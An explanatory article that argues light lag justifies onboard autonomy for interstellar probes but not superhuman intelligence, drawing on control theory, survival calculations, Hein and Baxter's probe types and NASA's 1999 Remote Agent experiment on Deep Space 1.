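# Do interstellar probes need superhuman judgment because signals take years to reach them?

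## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star. None has flown yet. NASA's two Voyagers, which left Earth in 1977 to tour the outer planets, have passed beyond the solar wind, but when Voyager 1 passes nearest to the star ahead of it in 40,000 years, it will still be about 1.7 light-years away. The first serious design study for an interstellar probe was Project Daedalus, in which the British Interplanetary Society worked out in the 1970s how a fusion-driven craft might fly past Barnard's Star.

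Designers since Project Daedalus have mostly assumed that an interstellar probe would have to run itself. Their usual reason is light lag, the time a signal takes to travel between the probe and Earth. No signal travels faster than light, so a controller on Earth who sent a question to a probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply. Some writers go further and infer from the lag that the machine on board would need a mind as broadly capable as a human one, or a better one.

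The round-trip delay, from question to answer, is twice the light lag. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the time for a signal to reach Mars as three to 22 minutes, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits, and the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, as 4.24 light-years. The last row below is a rougher estimate that assumes a galactic disc about 100,000 light-years across, with the Sun about 26,000 light-years from the centre.

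| Where the probe is | Light lag | Round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 1 day | 2 days |
| Proxima Centauri | about 4.25 years | about 8.5 years |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |
| Far side of the Galaxy | roughly 75,000 years | roughly 150,000 years |

Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day from Earth in November 2026, the same week NASA announced that the spacecraft had a fault and was transmitting a carrier signal with no data in it. The journalist Foust (2026) reports in *Light-day journey* that the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, was confident of a recovery but warned that diagnosing anything takes two days. Engineers can work around a two-day wait, but a probe at Proxima would receive the first helpful command eight and a half years after a fault.

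### Autonomy is one thing and intelligence another

Autonomy means choosing and carrying out actions without waiting for instructions. It does not imply any particular level of intelligence, and even a pacemaker has it. Hein and Baxter (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that ordinary spacecraft have it too. For example, a probe that loses its bearings can put itself into safe mode, in which it protects power, temperature and communications and waits for help, and a Mars rover will stop or back away from an unexpected obstacle. Both are examples of bounded autonomy, in which a machine has stated tasks, permitted actions and a fixed fallback for anything its instructions don't cover.

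General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks about as well as a capable human. Superhuman judgment means reliably making better decisions than the best human experts, or even a team of them, would make with the same information. A machine can have either without the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else, while any competent engineer is generally intelligent but not superhuman. General intelligence also doesn't imply autonomy, since a very intelligent adviser may be allowed only to answer questions.

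Writers blur these terms, mostly by using "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in different senses. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Hein (2016) uses it for an intelligence "superior to humans today". Hein and Baxter (2018) use it for a machine that performs a broad range of cognitive tasks about as well as humans or better. A reader told only that a probe "needs AGI" therefore cannot tell whether the author thinks it must exceed human intelligence or only match it.

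A recent metric shows how far delay alone can take the argument. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) defines an Autonomy Necessity Score:

ANS = min(1, log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5)

where τ is the communication delay in seconds. The score measures the least autonomy that physics forces on a mission, whatever its operators would prefer. A delay of one second gives 0.06, and controllers can then take every decision from the ground. A delay of just under three hours gives 0.8, and they can't. The score hits its ceiling of 1 at about 28 hours. Voyager 1 is therefore already at or within a hair of the top, and a probe at Proxima gets the same mark as one on the far side of the Galaxy, whether its job is to take six photographs or to found a colony. The formula has no term for how hard the decisions are. That is the right choice for a measure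 of autonomy, and it also means that a score of 1 is no evidence that the probe has to be intelligent.

### The argument in five steps

Few writers set the whole chain out, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. An answer from home takes years.
2. Some decisions cannot wait that long. Each has a decision deadline, after which the choice makes no difference or the chance has gone.
3. The probe must therefore make those decisions on board.
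4. Making them well in an unknown place takes general intelligence.
5. The hardest of them take more than human ability.

The years-long signal delay is a matter of physics, and nobody disputes it. Whether some decisions can't wait for a reply from Earth is an engineering question whose answer depends on the mission, including what the probe is there to do and what can go wrong with it. If some can't wait, the probe must make them on board. But a probe also makes a decision on board when a sensor reading at the target triggers a rule that engineers wrote decades earlier, so the argument up to this point doesn't rule out bounded autonomy.

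Step 4 shifts from how long signals take to how hard the probe's decisions are. A choice that must be made within an hour is already out of ground control's reach at Neptune, where the light lag exceeds four hours, and the same choice is no harder to get right at Proxima. Distance does leave more decisions to the probe, because problems that could have waited a week or a year no longer can. Some of these problems may also be too varied for any list of rules. That is plausible for some missions, but it is a conjecture about the tasks and does not follow from the length of the delay.

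Step 5 is conjecture too, and it has a further problem. Delay takes people out of the loop. What the mission loses is human judgment, so a machine with good human judgment would make up the whole loss. To get beyond that, one has to show that some task would defeat a team of human experts even if they were sitting on the probe with all the data in front of them, and light lag has no bearing on whether such tasks exist. (Speed is a different matter. A machine may have to act within microseconds to save an engine, but so does a fuse.)

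### Who asserts which version

The mild version, which claims only that the probe needs a capable machine on board, is common. In Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence Among the Stars* (2010), the writer Paul Gilster listed the then-current round-trip signal delays, from 31 hours and 34 minutes for Voyager 1 to between 82 and 164 weeks for a probe in the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun. Gilster concluded that with a delay of 4.2 years each way to Proxima, there was no chance of managing short-term problems from Earth. The onboard AI would have to navigate, make repairs, carry out scientific studies and plan its own arrival, but Gilster did not say it would have to do any of this better than a human.

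Other authors go from delay to advanced AI in a single sentence. *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes* (2021), a paper on where to look for alien relay stations, considers a probe of our own at around 1,000 astronomical units (Earth–Sun distances) from the Sun. It gives light travel times "of order weeks" as the reason why the onboard intelligence "must be at some advanced level of AI". The same passage notes that the Voyagers still work after 42 years. They run on 1970s electronics, at a round-trip delay that is now about a sixth of what such a probe would face. Six times the wait surely calls for more autonomy, but the sentence gives no reason why it should call for advanced AI.

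The most recent version of the argument, *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), gives a better reason for wanting intelligence, starting from travel time. It is a roadmap from a workshop in which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory played a large part, and Hein is among its co-authors. Mars became familiar through 22 missions, each of which drew on the findings of earlier ones. That method would take centuries in the outer Solar System, where the cruise alone can last a decade, and it is hopeless for exoplanets, the roadmap's most distant goal. One spacecraft must therefore do the work of the whole series by looking around, forming hypotheses, testing them and changing its own behaviour as it learns. Long delays, low bandwidth and intermittent contact are further reasons not to rely on the ground. This argument does support step 4, because it concerns ignorance of the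 target and not just waiting. Ono and colleagues ask for onboard intelligence that can make timely decisions about configuration, resources and science, which is demanding but doesn't require intelligence at or above human level.

Hein is careful about the same step, saying only that exploring a star system, or building things from local material, "might be AI-complete", meaning that only a machine of human-level intelligence could do it. If so, the probe would need AGI. Hein does not settle whether these tasks are AI-complete, and says that the capabilities needed depend very much on the mission's objectives. Hein also notes that the label has a poor record, since researchers once counted human-level image recognition as AI-complete and specialised programs later did it better than people.

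The clearest case of a mission designed to use AGI is Eray Özkural's preprint *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions* (2018), which extends a 2013 conference report. Özkural plans a one-way mission, launching in 2040, to either Tau Ceti, 11.9 light-years away, or Gliese 667C, 22 light-years away. He argues that intelligent probes are necessary "mainly due to communication latency", but allows that other factors may matter as much in practice: unmapped hazards on the way, a target system too little known for pre-programmed science, and the many faults to expect on a voyage that would take 132 years in one version of the plan.

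Özkural then offers three levels of mind. The simplest is a general-purpose manager with roughly animal-level intelligence, which hands out work to a set of narrow programs, one for each desk in a mission control room. The next is a human-level AI with the equivalent of university degrees in the relevant sciences. The most ambitious is a self-improving "trans-sapient" agent, also called an "artificial starfleet captain", which might solve repair problems that would otherwise take a large community of scientists. Özkural presents this ability as an advantage of advanced AI, not as a requirement for the mission. Özkural rejects human astronauts because they and their life support weigh too much, but says they would "fit the bill". This implies that the task does not require more than human judgment.

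The preprint also illustrates that intelligence and freedom of action can vary separately. Özkural worries that fully autonomous agents may develop drives of their own, and so proposes a "semi-autonomous" one. It would try to discover and send home as much information as possible, within limits on its energy, its resources and the region of space and time in which it may operate. It would also be forbidden to interfere with any intelligent beings it meets. A possibly superhuman mind would therefore have something close to bounded autonomy, although its goal is far more open than the stated tasks of an ordinary spacecraft.

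The passage most likely to be read as a defence of step 5 is in Hein and Baxter's introduction. They write that advanced probes, meaning ones that copy themselves or talk to extraterrestrials, would require artificial intelligence similar to the human kind "or even superior in broad task categories". That sentence does not cover interstellar probes in general. They later write that space colonies and terraforming, the remaking of a whole planet, call for a broad range of abilities "at similar or superior levels to humans". A machine of human level would meet both requirements, since each allows for similar or superior ability.

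None of these authors defends the strictly superhuman version, on which light lag requires an interstellar probe to out-think the best people. Özkural comes closest, but treats superhuman intelligence as an option. The claim with real support in print is step 4, though that support is often conditional. Gilster's later Centauri Dreams post, *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019), leaves out the conditions and states the need much more strongly than the Hein and Baxter paper it describes. The post says deep space mandates work on AI that leads to a comprehensive, human-like intelligence, and refers to a need for powerful AGI beyond the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies past Neptune.

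### Hein and Baxter's four probes

Andreas Hein, a space systems engineer, and Stephen Baxter, a science fiction novelist, wrote the fullest paper on what an interstellar probe's AI would have to do. They sort probes into four types by purpose.

The **Explorer** carries out a science plan that people fixed before launch, in a system whose main features they already know from telescopes. It can make spare parts from stored designs. Daedalus is an example. Hein and Baxter are clear that an Explorer could not wait for orders when something new turns up, as today's probes do. At Alpha Centauri it would have to steer into orbit in a double-star system, release sub-probes, coordinate their communications and cope with equipment failures. Yet they rate the basic Explorer's abilities as similar to those of existing interplanetary spacecraft, and think its software could consist of pattern recognition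 and task scheduling that existed in 2018. It would not even count as an agent under the definition they adopt. On their account, the first three steps of the argument apply to the Explorer, but the fourth does not.

A **Philosopher** devises its own science. It notices the unexpected, forms hypotheses and tests them, as a NASA study had already proposed for machines in 1980. It can also make limited use of local material. Hein and Baxter include in this type Frank Tipler's self-replicating probes, which use such material to build copies of themselves and send them onward. The **Founder** builds on a large scale. It prepares a habitat for humans, and might also terraform a planet or raise a first generation of colonists from embryos. The **Ambassador** handles contact with another civilisation, an idea Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960.

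Their table of capabilities assigns tasks to the types as follows.

| Capability | Explorer | Philosopher | Founder | Ambassador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Signal pattern recognition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Devising scientific hypotheses | | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing hypotheses | | yes | yes | yes |
| Identifying resources | | | yes | |
| Conceiving designs | | | yes | |
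| Processing resources | | | yes | |
| Construction | | | yes | |
| Verification, validation and testing | | | yes | |
| Universal translation | | | | yes |
| Conversation | | | | yes |

The table shows how much the word "probe" covers, but it has gaps. It assigns resource and construction tasks only to the Founder, although a Philosopher that copies itself would need them too. It also has no row for navigation or handling faults, where a late answer from Earth is most likely to end the mission. Hein and Baxter sort tasks by kind rather than by deadline, so the table doesn't show which of these abilities light lag makes necessary.

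They also offer a formal comparison, using a measure that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls pragmatic general intelligence:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and g is a goal. The factor ν(μ) is the probability of meeting that environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of that goal in it, and V is the reward the agent can expect there over a given period. The sum runs over all environments, goals and periods. Hein and Baxter assume that an Explorer, whose software learned from the Solar System, earns a reward close to zero anywhere sufficiently unlike it. The Explorer's Π then falls to zero as the target becomes less like the Solar System. This result only restates the assumption, which looks too strong, since a camera on a timetable would return something of value from almost any star. The measure also adds breadth and depth together. In Hein and Baxter's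 example, an agent that scores 0.2 on each of two goals ranks equal to one that scores 0.4 on a single goal. A high Π therefore does not prove general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

Under the heading "Do we need an AGI?", they answer in a few sentences that most applications don't need one. Mission objectives come down to specific tasks, which narrow but high-performance AI could in principle accomplish, and their answer depends heavily on that "in principle". They consider general abilities necessary only where the tasks themselves demand them, and give the Founder as their example. Oddly, they don't mention the Ambassador here, though a page earlier they expect contact to need much more sophisticated AI than a chatbot, with social intelligence and a feel for ambiguity.

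Hein and Baxter estimate that a computer equal to a human brain, which they take to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, would need 40 tons of processors, 100 of solar cells, 100 of radiators and 20 of other equipment on a probe of the 2050s. Özkural fits a far more capable machine into one kilogram, partly by assuming that the brain does about 26,000 times less computation, so neither estimate deserves much trust. The power supply in Hein and Baxter's design matters more than the mass. Their AI payload runs on starlight, so it would stay switched off between the stars until the probe arrives. A much simpler system would have to look after the ship during the cruise, when faults could occur over decades and help from home could not arrive in time.

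## Which decisions cannot wait for an answer from home?

Whether an answer from home arrives in time depends on the round-trip delay, T, and the decision deadline, D, counted from when the probe detects that a decision is needed. If T/D is greater than 1, the answer arrives too late, and the probe must decide on board or not at all. If T/D is well below 1, people at home can decide, however far away the probe is. A round-trip delay of eight and a half years is far too long for a probe about to hit something, but it hardly matters for one that might dig into a billion-year-old crater.

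For ordinary spacecraft, engineers already compare how long it takes to command the craft from Earth with how quickly the craft or its surroundings can change. In *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020) argue that when commanding takes longer, a strict advance plan can't guarantee safe control and the craft needs autonomous functions. They add that predictability also matters. A timer is enough for a fast event if engineers can foresee it to the second.

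The wait for an answer is longer than the light travel time, because people also need antenna time, enough data to see what is wrong, and time to think. Inside the Solar System, these needs can matter more than distance. One proposed Mercury lander would be out of contact for six weeks of night, though its signals would take only minutes to reach Earth. Ono and colleagues point out that the data rate drops sharply when a spacecraft is in trouble, as it did for the Jupiter orbiter Galileo and the test craft Deep Space 1.

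At Proxima, the number of exchanges with Earth matters much more than the time spent deliberating, since a month of deliberation would add only 1% to the wait. Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data in November 2023 and returned to normal science by June 2024, according to *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026). Those seven months were long enough for roughly a hundred round trips. A repair that needed only ten would take 85 years at Proxima. For a diagnosis, then, the time to compare with D is T multiplied by the number of exchanges.

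Writers on interstellar travel often leave D out. *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel* (2023) works out when signals would reach accelerating spacecraft, and concludes from the long delays alone that the craft and their crews "must accept highly autonomous operations". That is right for emergencies, but it doesn't follow for every decision on board. NASA is more careful. In criteria quoted in the thesis *LLMSat* (2024), it recommends autonomy when decisions come faster than communication allows, and when a time-critical decision has to happen on the vehicle. It also gives two reasons that can hold even when there is no hurry: the full data on board would support a better decision than the fraction sent home, or local decisions would make the system simpler and more robust.

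### Urgent decisions and hard decisions

The deadlines below are order-of-magnitude guesses for a probe that brakes into orbit, lands and perhaps builds something. The Mars column is based on a signal round trip of 14 minutes.

| Decision | Time available | T/D at Mars | T/D at Proxima | What the choice involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a boulder while landing | 10 seconds | 84 | 27 million | Measuring and steering |
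| Make the craft safe after a fault | 5 minutes | 2.8 | 900,000 | Switching to backups, shutting down loads |
| Point a camera during a flyby | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 450,000 | Tracking a target |
| Correct the burn that puts the craft into orbit | 1 hour | 0.23 | 75,000 | Comparing actual with planned motion |
| Find the cause of a fault and repair it | 10 years in safe mode | near 0 | 0.85 per exchange | Engineering diagnosis |
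| Choose a landing site from orbit | 30 years | near 0 | 0.28 | Weighing science against risk |
| Start a mine | no natural deadline | near 0 | near 0 | Geology, design, planning |
| Launch a copy of the probe | no natural deadline | near 0 | near 0 | Judging whether the copy is sound and where it should go |

The most urgent decisions in the table need speed and precision but little breadth. Engineers automated such tasks long ago. According to Amini and colleagues, they started with guidance, control and fault protection because the timescales were short. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) gives a similar list: landing, aiming instruments during short flybys, and reacting to a fault so that the craft stays healthy while it contacts Earth for guidance. On the scale in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), an automatic switch to safe mode belongs to Level 0, where ground controllers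 still determine everything else the spacecraft does. The spacecraft may not carry out its own plans for dealing with faults and risks until Level 3.

Fast decisions can still be technically demanding. NASA's Deep Impact mission had to steer a small craft into a comet 7 kilometres across at 10 kilometres a second, so a timing error of one second meant a miss. The craft navigated by itself because nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from Earth beforehand. No pilot on Earth could have done the job, but the software had one task, and engineers could model its behaviour well enough to trust it.

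Fault handling takes up two rows because safe mode changes the deadline. A fault that would otherwise destroy the craft in minutes can wait for as long as the craft can survive in safe mode.

But stopping normal work to wait for help is not always safe. The asteroid probe Dawn flew on a low-thrust electric engine that had to run almost continuously, and four days of missed thrust delayed its first planned orbit around Ceres by 26 days. Amini and colleagues cite an estimate that missing seven days would have delayed it by about 50. An interstellar probe braking from 5% of the speed of light could tolerate far less delay. At that speed it covers 1.3 billion kilometres a day, nearly the distance from the Sun to Saturn. If its engine stayed off for 8.5 years while it waited for help, it would pass through the target system and out the other side. Its software would have to get the engine running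 again itself. This is the strongest case for a capable machine among the urgent tasks, because an engine can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance.

The hardest choices in the table, by contrast, can mostly wait. Ore stays where it is, and a finished copy can remain in orbit while people at home check the test results. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a self-copying probe that leaves some functions, including parts of its navigation, to controllers on Earth, on the grounds that AI was not yet ready for them.

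Some decisions are both hard and urgent. A lander on Venus or on Jupiter's moon Europa would have to choose its samples quickly, before the heat or radiation destroyed it. A flyby probe that encountered something unexpected would have minutes or hours to decide what to observe. These cases are the best support for step 4 of the argument, from delay to general intelligence. But their deadlines come partly from the mission's design. An orbiter that lasts for decades has years to settle questions that a flyby probe must settle at once, so mission planners can sometimes make a probe more durable instead of more intelligent.

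### A score with no deadline in it

The Autonomy Necessity Score, min(1, log₁₀(T + 1) / 5) with T in seconds, shows what goes wrong when the deadline drops out. J. de Curtò and colleagues work it out for seven missions in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*. For Mars they take a delay of 840 seconds, and for buoys floating on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan, 9,521 seconds:

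Mars: log₁₀(841) / 5 = 0.585

Saturn: log₁₀(9,522) / 5 = 0.796

They calibrated the formula so that none of their missions would reach the ceiling. Voyager 1, whose round trip is now 172,800 seconds, goes past it:

Voyager 1: log₁₀(172,801) / 5 = 1.048, which the formula caps at 1

Voyager 1 therefore gets the maximum score, but people still command it. In early September 2026, engineers turned off three of its devices and replaced them, all at once, with three that use less power, to keep the craft warm as its electricity supply shrinks. Without the swap, they would have had to turn off another science instrument as early as summer 2027, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). They had about nine months to act and a signal round trip of two days, so T/D was less than 0.01.

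De Curtò and colleagues describe their score as derived from the ratio of delay to "critical-event timescale", which is the right comparison, and they plot the two against each other in a graph. But the event's timescale never enters the formula. As a result, a set of navigation satellites around Mars gets the same 0.585 as a spacecraft landing on Mars. The landing lasts seven minutes, half the round trip, so T/D is 2 and nobody on Earth can intervene. A navigation satellite that has drifted a little could presumably wait a week for a correction, which would put T/D at about 0.001. The formula also fails at short range. A swarm of underwater minesweepers with a delay of a tenth of a second scores 0.008, close to no need for autonomy at all, although it works in real time among mines. (The paper goes on to test language models as onboard advisers, but that concerns the quality of decisions,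 on which the score has no bearing.)

### Errors that grow while the correction is on its way

Some problems have no sharp deadline but get steadily worse, so every correction arrives after the situation has changed. Control theory gives an exact limit for the simplest case.

Suppose an error x grows in proportion to its own size, at rate a. It might be the temperature of a battery that heats up faster the hotter it gets. Left alone, the error multiplies by e, about 2.7, in every period of length 1/a. A proportional controller measures the error and pushes back with a strength k times what it measured. If there is no delay, any k larger than a will shrink the error. If the measurement has to travel home and the command has to travel back, the push answers an error that is already T out of date:

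dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, analyse this equation and show that the error dies away only if

T < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

The right-hand side depends on how hard the controller pushes. The longest tolerable delay is 0.94/a when k is 1.1 times a. It falls to 0.60/a when k is twice a, and to 0.15/a when k is ten times a. A weaker push tolerates a longer delay, but even the weakest one that works tolerates less than 1/a. So proportional feedback can hold the error only if aT is less than 1. With a longer delay, a weak push can't keep up with the error's growth, and a strong one continues after the error has gone, driving it the other way.

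An error can be controlled in this way only if it takes longer than about 0.69 T to double, where T is the round-trip signal time. That minimum doubling time is half an hour for Mars at its farthest, almost six years at Proxima, and nearly 1,400 years at 1,000 light-years.

This applies only to errors that grow faster the larger they get. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that if a disturbance dies out by itself, the tolerable delay is infinite, because the controller doesn't need to act. A spacecraft drifting off course in empty space is an intermediate case. An uncorrected sideways speed of one metre a second adds up to a miss of about 270,000 kilometres over 8.5 years, which is less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The miss grows at the same rate however large it gets, and sufficiently gentle corrections can deal with it at any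 delay. People at home could therefore steer the spacecraft for most of a long cruise.

They can also do better than proportional feedback. A predictive controller uses the latest measurement and the commands already on their way to calculate the probe's state when the next command will arrive. It then sends the correction for that state. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that with perfect measurements and a perfect model, once the first command has arrived, this works exactly as if there were no delay, so the condition aT < 1 no longer applies.

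Prediction can't shorten the first wait, during which the error grows by a factor of e^(aT). It also can't remove measurement errors, which grow by the same factor before a command based on the measurement takes effect. When there are such errors, Kunisch and Rodrigues prove only that the system settles to within a distance of its target proportional to the error in the estimate of its state. A plan that is never updated is worse, because any small mistake in its starting point can keep growing.

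Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that every controller amplifies measurement noise by at least e^(aT) in the worst case. Their example is a person balancing a stick by hand, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds between seeing and moving. For a stick 1.5 metres long, the factor is about 2.6 if the person watches the tip. A stick a quarter as long falls twice as fast, which raises the factor above 6. The shorter stick is much harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer.

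Errors that grow quickly are a strong reason to put a controller on board, but not a reason to make it intelligent. On a probe at Proxima, an error that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 360 before a correction can arrive from Earth, which may be tolerable if the instruments are very good. An error that doubles every month grows by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁰, and no instrument is good enough for that. This limit applies to any controller on Earth, however intelligent, but a thermostat on the probe avoids it because its delay is close to zero.

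### What does waiting cost?

A decision with no deadline can wait, but the probe may not last until the answer comes. If it runs a constant risk r of being lost in any year, its chance of surviving a wait of T years is

S = e^(−rT)

The table gives the share of probes lost while waiting for one answer.

| Distance | Wait | Lost at r = 0.01% a year | Lost at r = 0.1% | Lost at r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
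| Proxima | 8.5 years | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 18% | 86% | practically all |

If 0.1% of waiting probes are lost each year, fewer than one in a hundred would be lost while waiting for an answer from home at Proxima, compared with about 86 in a hundred at 1,000 light-years. About half would be lost at 350 light-years.

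Nobody knows r, the yearly risk of losing a probe. NASA has lost neither Voyager in 49 years, or 98 probe-years. If the risk were 3% a year, the chance of both lasting that long would be only about 5%, so the true figure for craft like these is probably lower. But we can't tell from this record whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%, and a probe near another star would face different dangers. Even at 3%, a little over a fifth of the probes would be lost during an 8.5-year wait, which might be acceptable if waiting prevented a serious mistake.

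Whether the wait is worth it depends on how much better the answer from home would be. Let p be the chance that the probe's own choice succeeds, and q the chance that the choice made at home would. Waiting is the better policy if

q · e^(−rT) > p

If r is again 0.1%, a probe at Proxima that would succeed 80% of the time on its own should wait if people at home could raise that to 81%. At 1,000 light-years, waiting for even a perfect answer would succeed only 13.5% of the time, because most probes would be lost before the answer arrived. A probe that would make the right decision only one time in five should therefore decide on its own.

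As distance grows, a probe has to make more of the hard decisions itself, including ones with no deadline. Ono and colleagues call the transfer of authority to onboard intelligence the "only pathway" past the limits of communication. That is nearly true of every decision at a distant target, but at a near one it is true only of decisions that can't wait. Distance also lowers the standard that onboard judgment must meet to be better than waiting, and at 1,000 light-years that standard is far below human level. A probe that succeeds one time in five still fails the other four, so its builders may want much better judgment than that, but because the task is difficult and failure is expensive rather than because signals take years.

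The rule also treats every failure as no worse than losing the probe. Some mistakes could be worse, such as contaminating a world that has life. If the possible harm is large enough, it is better to wait and probably lose the probe than to guess.

Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification, because machines wear out. Each Voyager loses about 4 watts of power a year as its plutonium decays, so it would lose 34 watts during one 8.5-year wait, and engineers are already switching off instruments to save electricity. A probe with that kind of power supply could not wait 2,000 years, but one that ran on starlight might if its electronics lasted. A probe can still do other work while it waits for an answer. For example, it can keep mapping a planet until it hears where to land, and the maps may be most of the mission's purpose.

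Even a probe in no danger can lose something by waiting for an answer. A volcanic plume will be gone long before anyone at home can ask for a closer look. And if probes copy themselves from star to star, waiting slows the whole expansion. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) simulates such a fleet on the assumption that messages between probes arrive instantly, which is reasonable only if signals travel much faster than the probes.

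Consulting home is slower than consulting a neighbour, because home gets farther away with each step. Imagine a line of stars, each a distance d from the last, and probes that travel at speed v and ask home for permission before every new launch. The wait at the nth star is 2nd/c, where c is the speed of light. Over n stars the waits add up to n(n + 1)d/c, against a total travel time of nd/v. The ratio of waiting to travelling is therefore

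(n + 1) · v/c

If a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light asks home for permission before every launch, by the ninth star it has spent as long waiting for replies as travelling. With stars five light-years apart, that is 450 years of each. At a hundredth of the speed of light, waiting time doesn't catch up with travel time until the 99th star, so a slow fleet could ask permission for every launch over several hundred light-years without doubling the journey time.

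## What have spacecraft decided alone, and when did they need people?

Spacecraft already make their most urgent decisions alone, and nearly all of them do so with software too simple to be called intelligent. The simplest kind is the command sequence, a list of timed actions. Voyager 1's main sequence lasts a year and then restarts itself, as Matsumoto (2016), an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explains in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*. Engineers add other activities in three-month batches, but the craft would continue its regular measurements without them. In 1989 they also stored a table of the directions its antenna would need to point to stay aimed at Earth until 2020.

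A sequence doesn't adjust to what happens along the way, so engineers add rules, known as fault protection, that trigger an action when the craft's sensors give a certain reading. For example, Voyager 1's computers switch to the backup thrusters if they detect a problem with the set in use. According to NASA JPL, fault protection also puts the craft into safe mode to give engineers time to find the cause of a problem.

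The Voyagers also have rules for what to do if they lose contact with Earth. Each craft has a six-week timer, which engineers try to reset every week by sending a command. If the timer runs out, the craft starts a routine for lost commands. If the craft can no longer receive commands, a backup program takes over and continues the mission on a smaller scale. Engineers first wrote such a program for Voyager 2 after its backup receiver failed in 1978, and later added one to Voyager 1. By 2016 neither craft had needed its backup program.

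Other tasks need measurement as well as rules. Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in 1998 to test new technology, navigated by photographing asteroids. A nearby asteroid appears to shift against the stars as the craft moves, so pictures of several asteroids reveal where the craft is. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, its computer compared pictures of the ground with a stored map and steered towards a safe spot. A signal took eleven minutes to reach Earth, so when controllers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had already been on the ground for about four minutes.

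These are all cases of bounded autonomy, in which engineers had made most of the choices beforehand. In 1999 NASA tested a program that made more of the choices itself.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

A program called Remote Agent ran Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. Operators gave it goals instead of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the stored mission plan contained only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day on navigation and to run the engine for at most 12 hours. Three main components turned these goals into action.

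The **planner** worked out which tasks would achieve the goals, and in what order. Its model of the spacecraft included rules such as "the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it". If the goal was to navigate, the planner scheduled asteroid pictures, found that the camera pointed the wrong way, and added a turn. When two tasks clashed, it tried another arrangement.

The **executive** carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, sent them one at a time and checked the results. If a command failed, it tried another method or requested a repair. If that failed too, it dropped the plan, put the craft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

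The diagnosis program, Livingstone, used a model of the spacecraft to track the state of each part. It looked for a combination of states that would explain both the commands and the sensor readings. Suppose the executive has ordered the camera off, but a sensor shows that it is still drawing power. Either the switch is stuck or the sensor is wrong. If the camera also keeps answering commands, a faulty sensor alone can't explain the evidence, so a stuck switch is more likely. Livingstone then used the same model to find a way around the fault.

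Because Livingstone reasoned from a model, engineers had to describe the spacecraft's parts and how each could behave, but they didn't have to write a separate rule for every combination of faults. Bernard and colleagues write that the whole system's autonomy was "not qualitatively different" from conventional fault protection, and that engineers could predict its behaviour within certain bounds. The system also needed very little computing power, with 32 megabytes of memory and at most 45% of a 20-megahertz processor.

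Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that, before the flight, one programme of simulator tests on Remote Agent exposed more than 800 bugs in six months. As a safeguard, a single command from either Earth or the craft's ordinary fault protection would disable Remote Agent completely.

On 6 May, shortly before the Remote Agent experiment, Deep Space 1 had an unrelated fault and went into safe mode. Its team took about a week to recover it fully, which used up much of the time set aside for the experiment. The project therefore skipped an easier 12-hour trial and went straight to a two-day one.

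When the run began on 17 May, the planner searched for its first plan in a different order than it had in rehearsal. The plan was correct, but engineers later found that the planner had been solving a slightly different problem, because the list of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the ground.

The engineers had also simulated a fault in which the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off, detected the failure and made a new plan that left the camera running. The software took its navigation pictures while the craft was out of contact with Earth, then started the engine.

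At about seven the next morning, controllers realised that Remote Agent had failed to turn the engine off on time. The spacecraft was healthy and most of Remote Agent seemed to be working, but it had stopped making progress on its plan. The controllers sent simple commands to Remote Agent's executive to gather information, then ended the run.

By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time, and the programmers had left out a piece of code that should have stopped them from interfering with each other. If events happened in an unlucky order, each part would wait forever for a signal from the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

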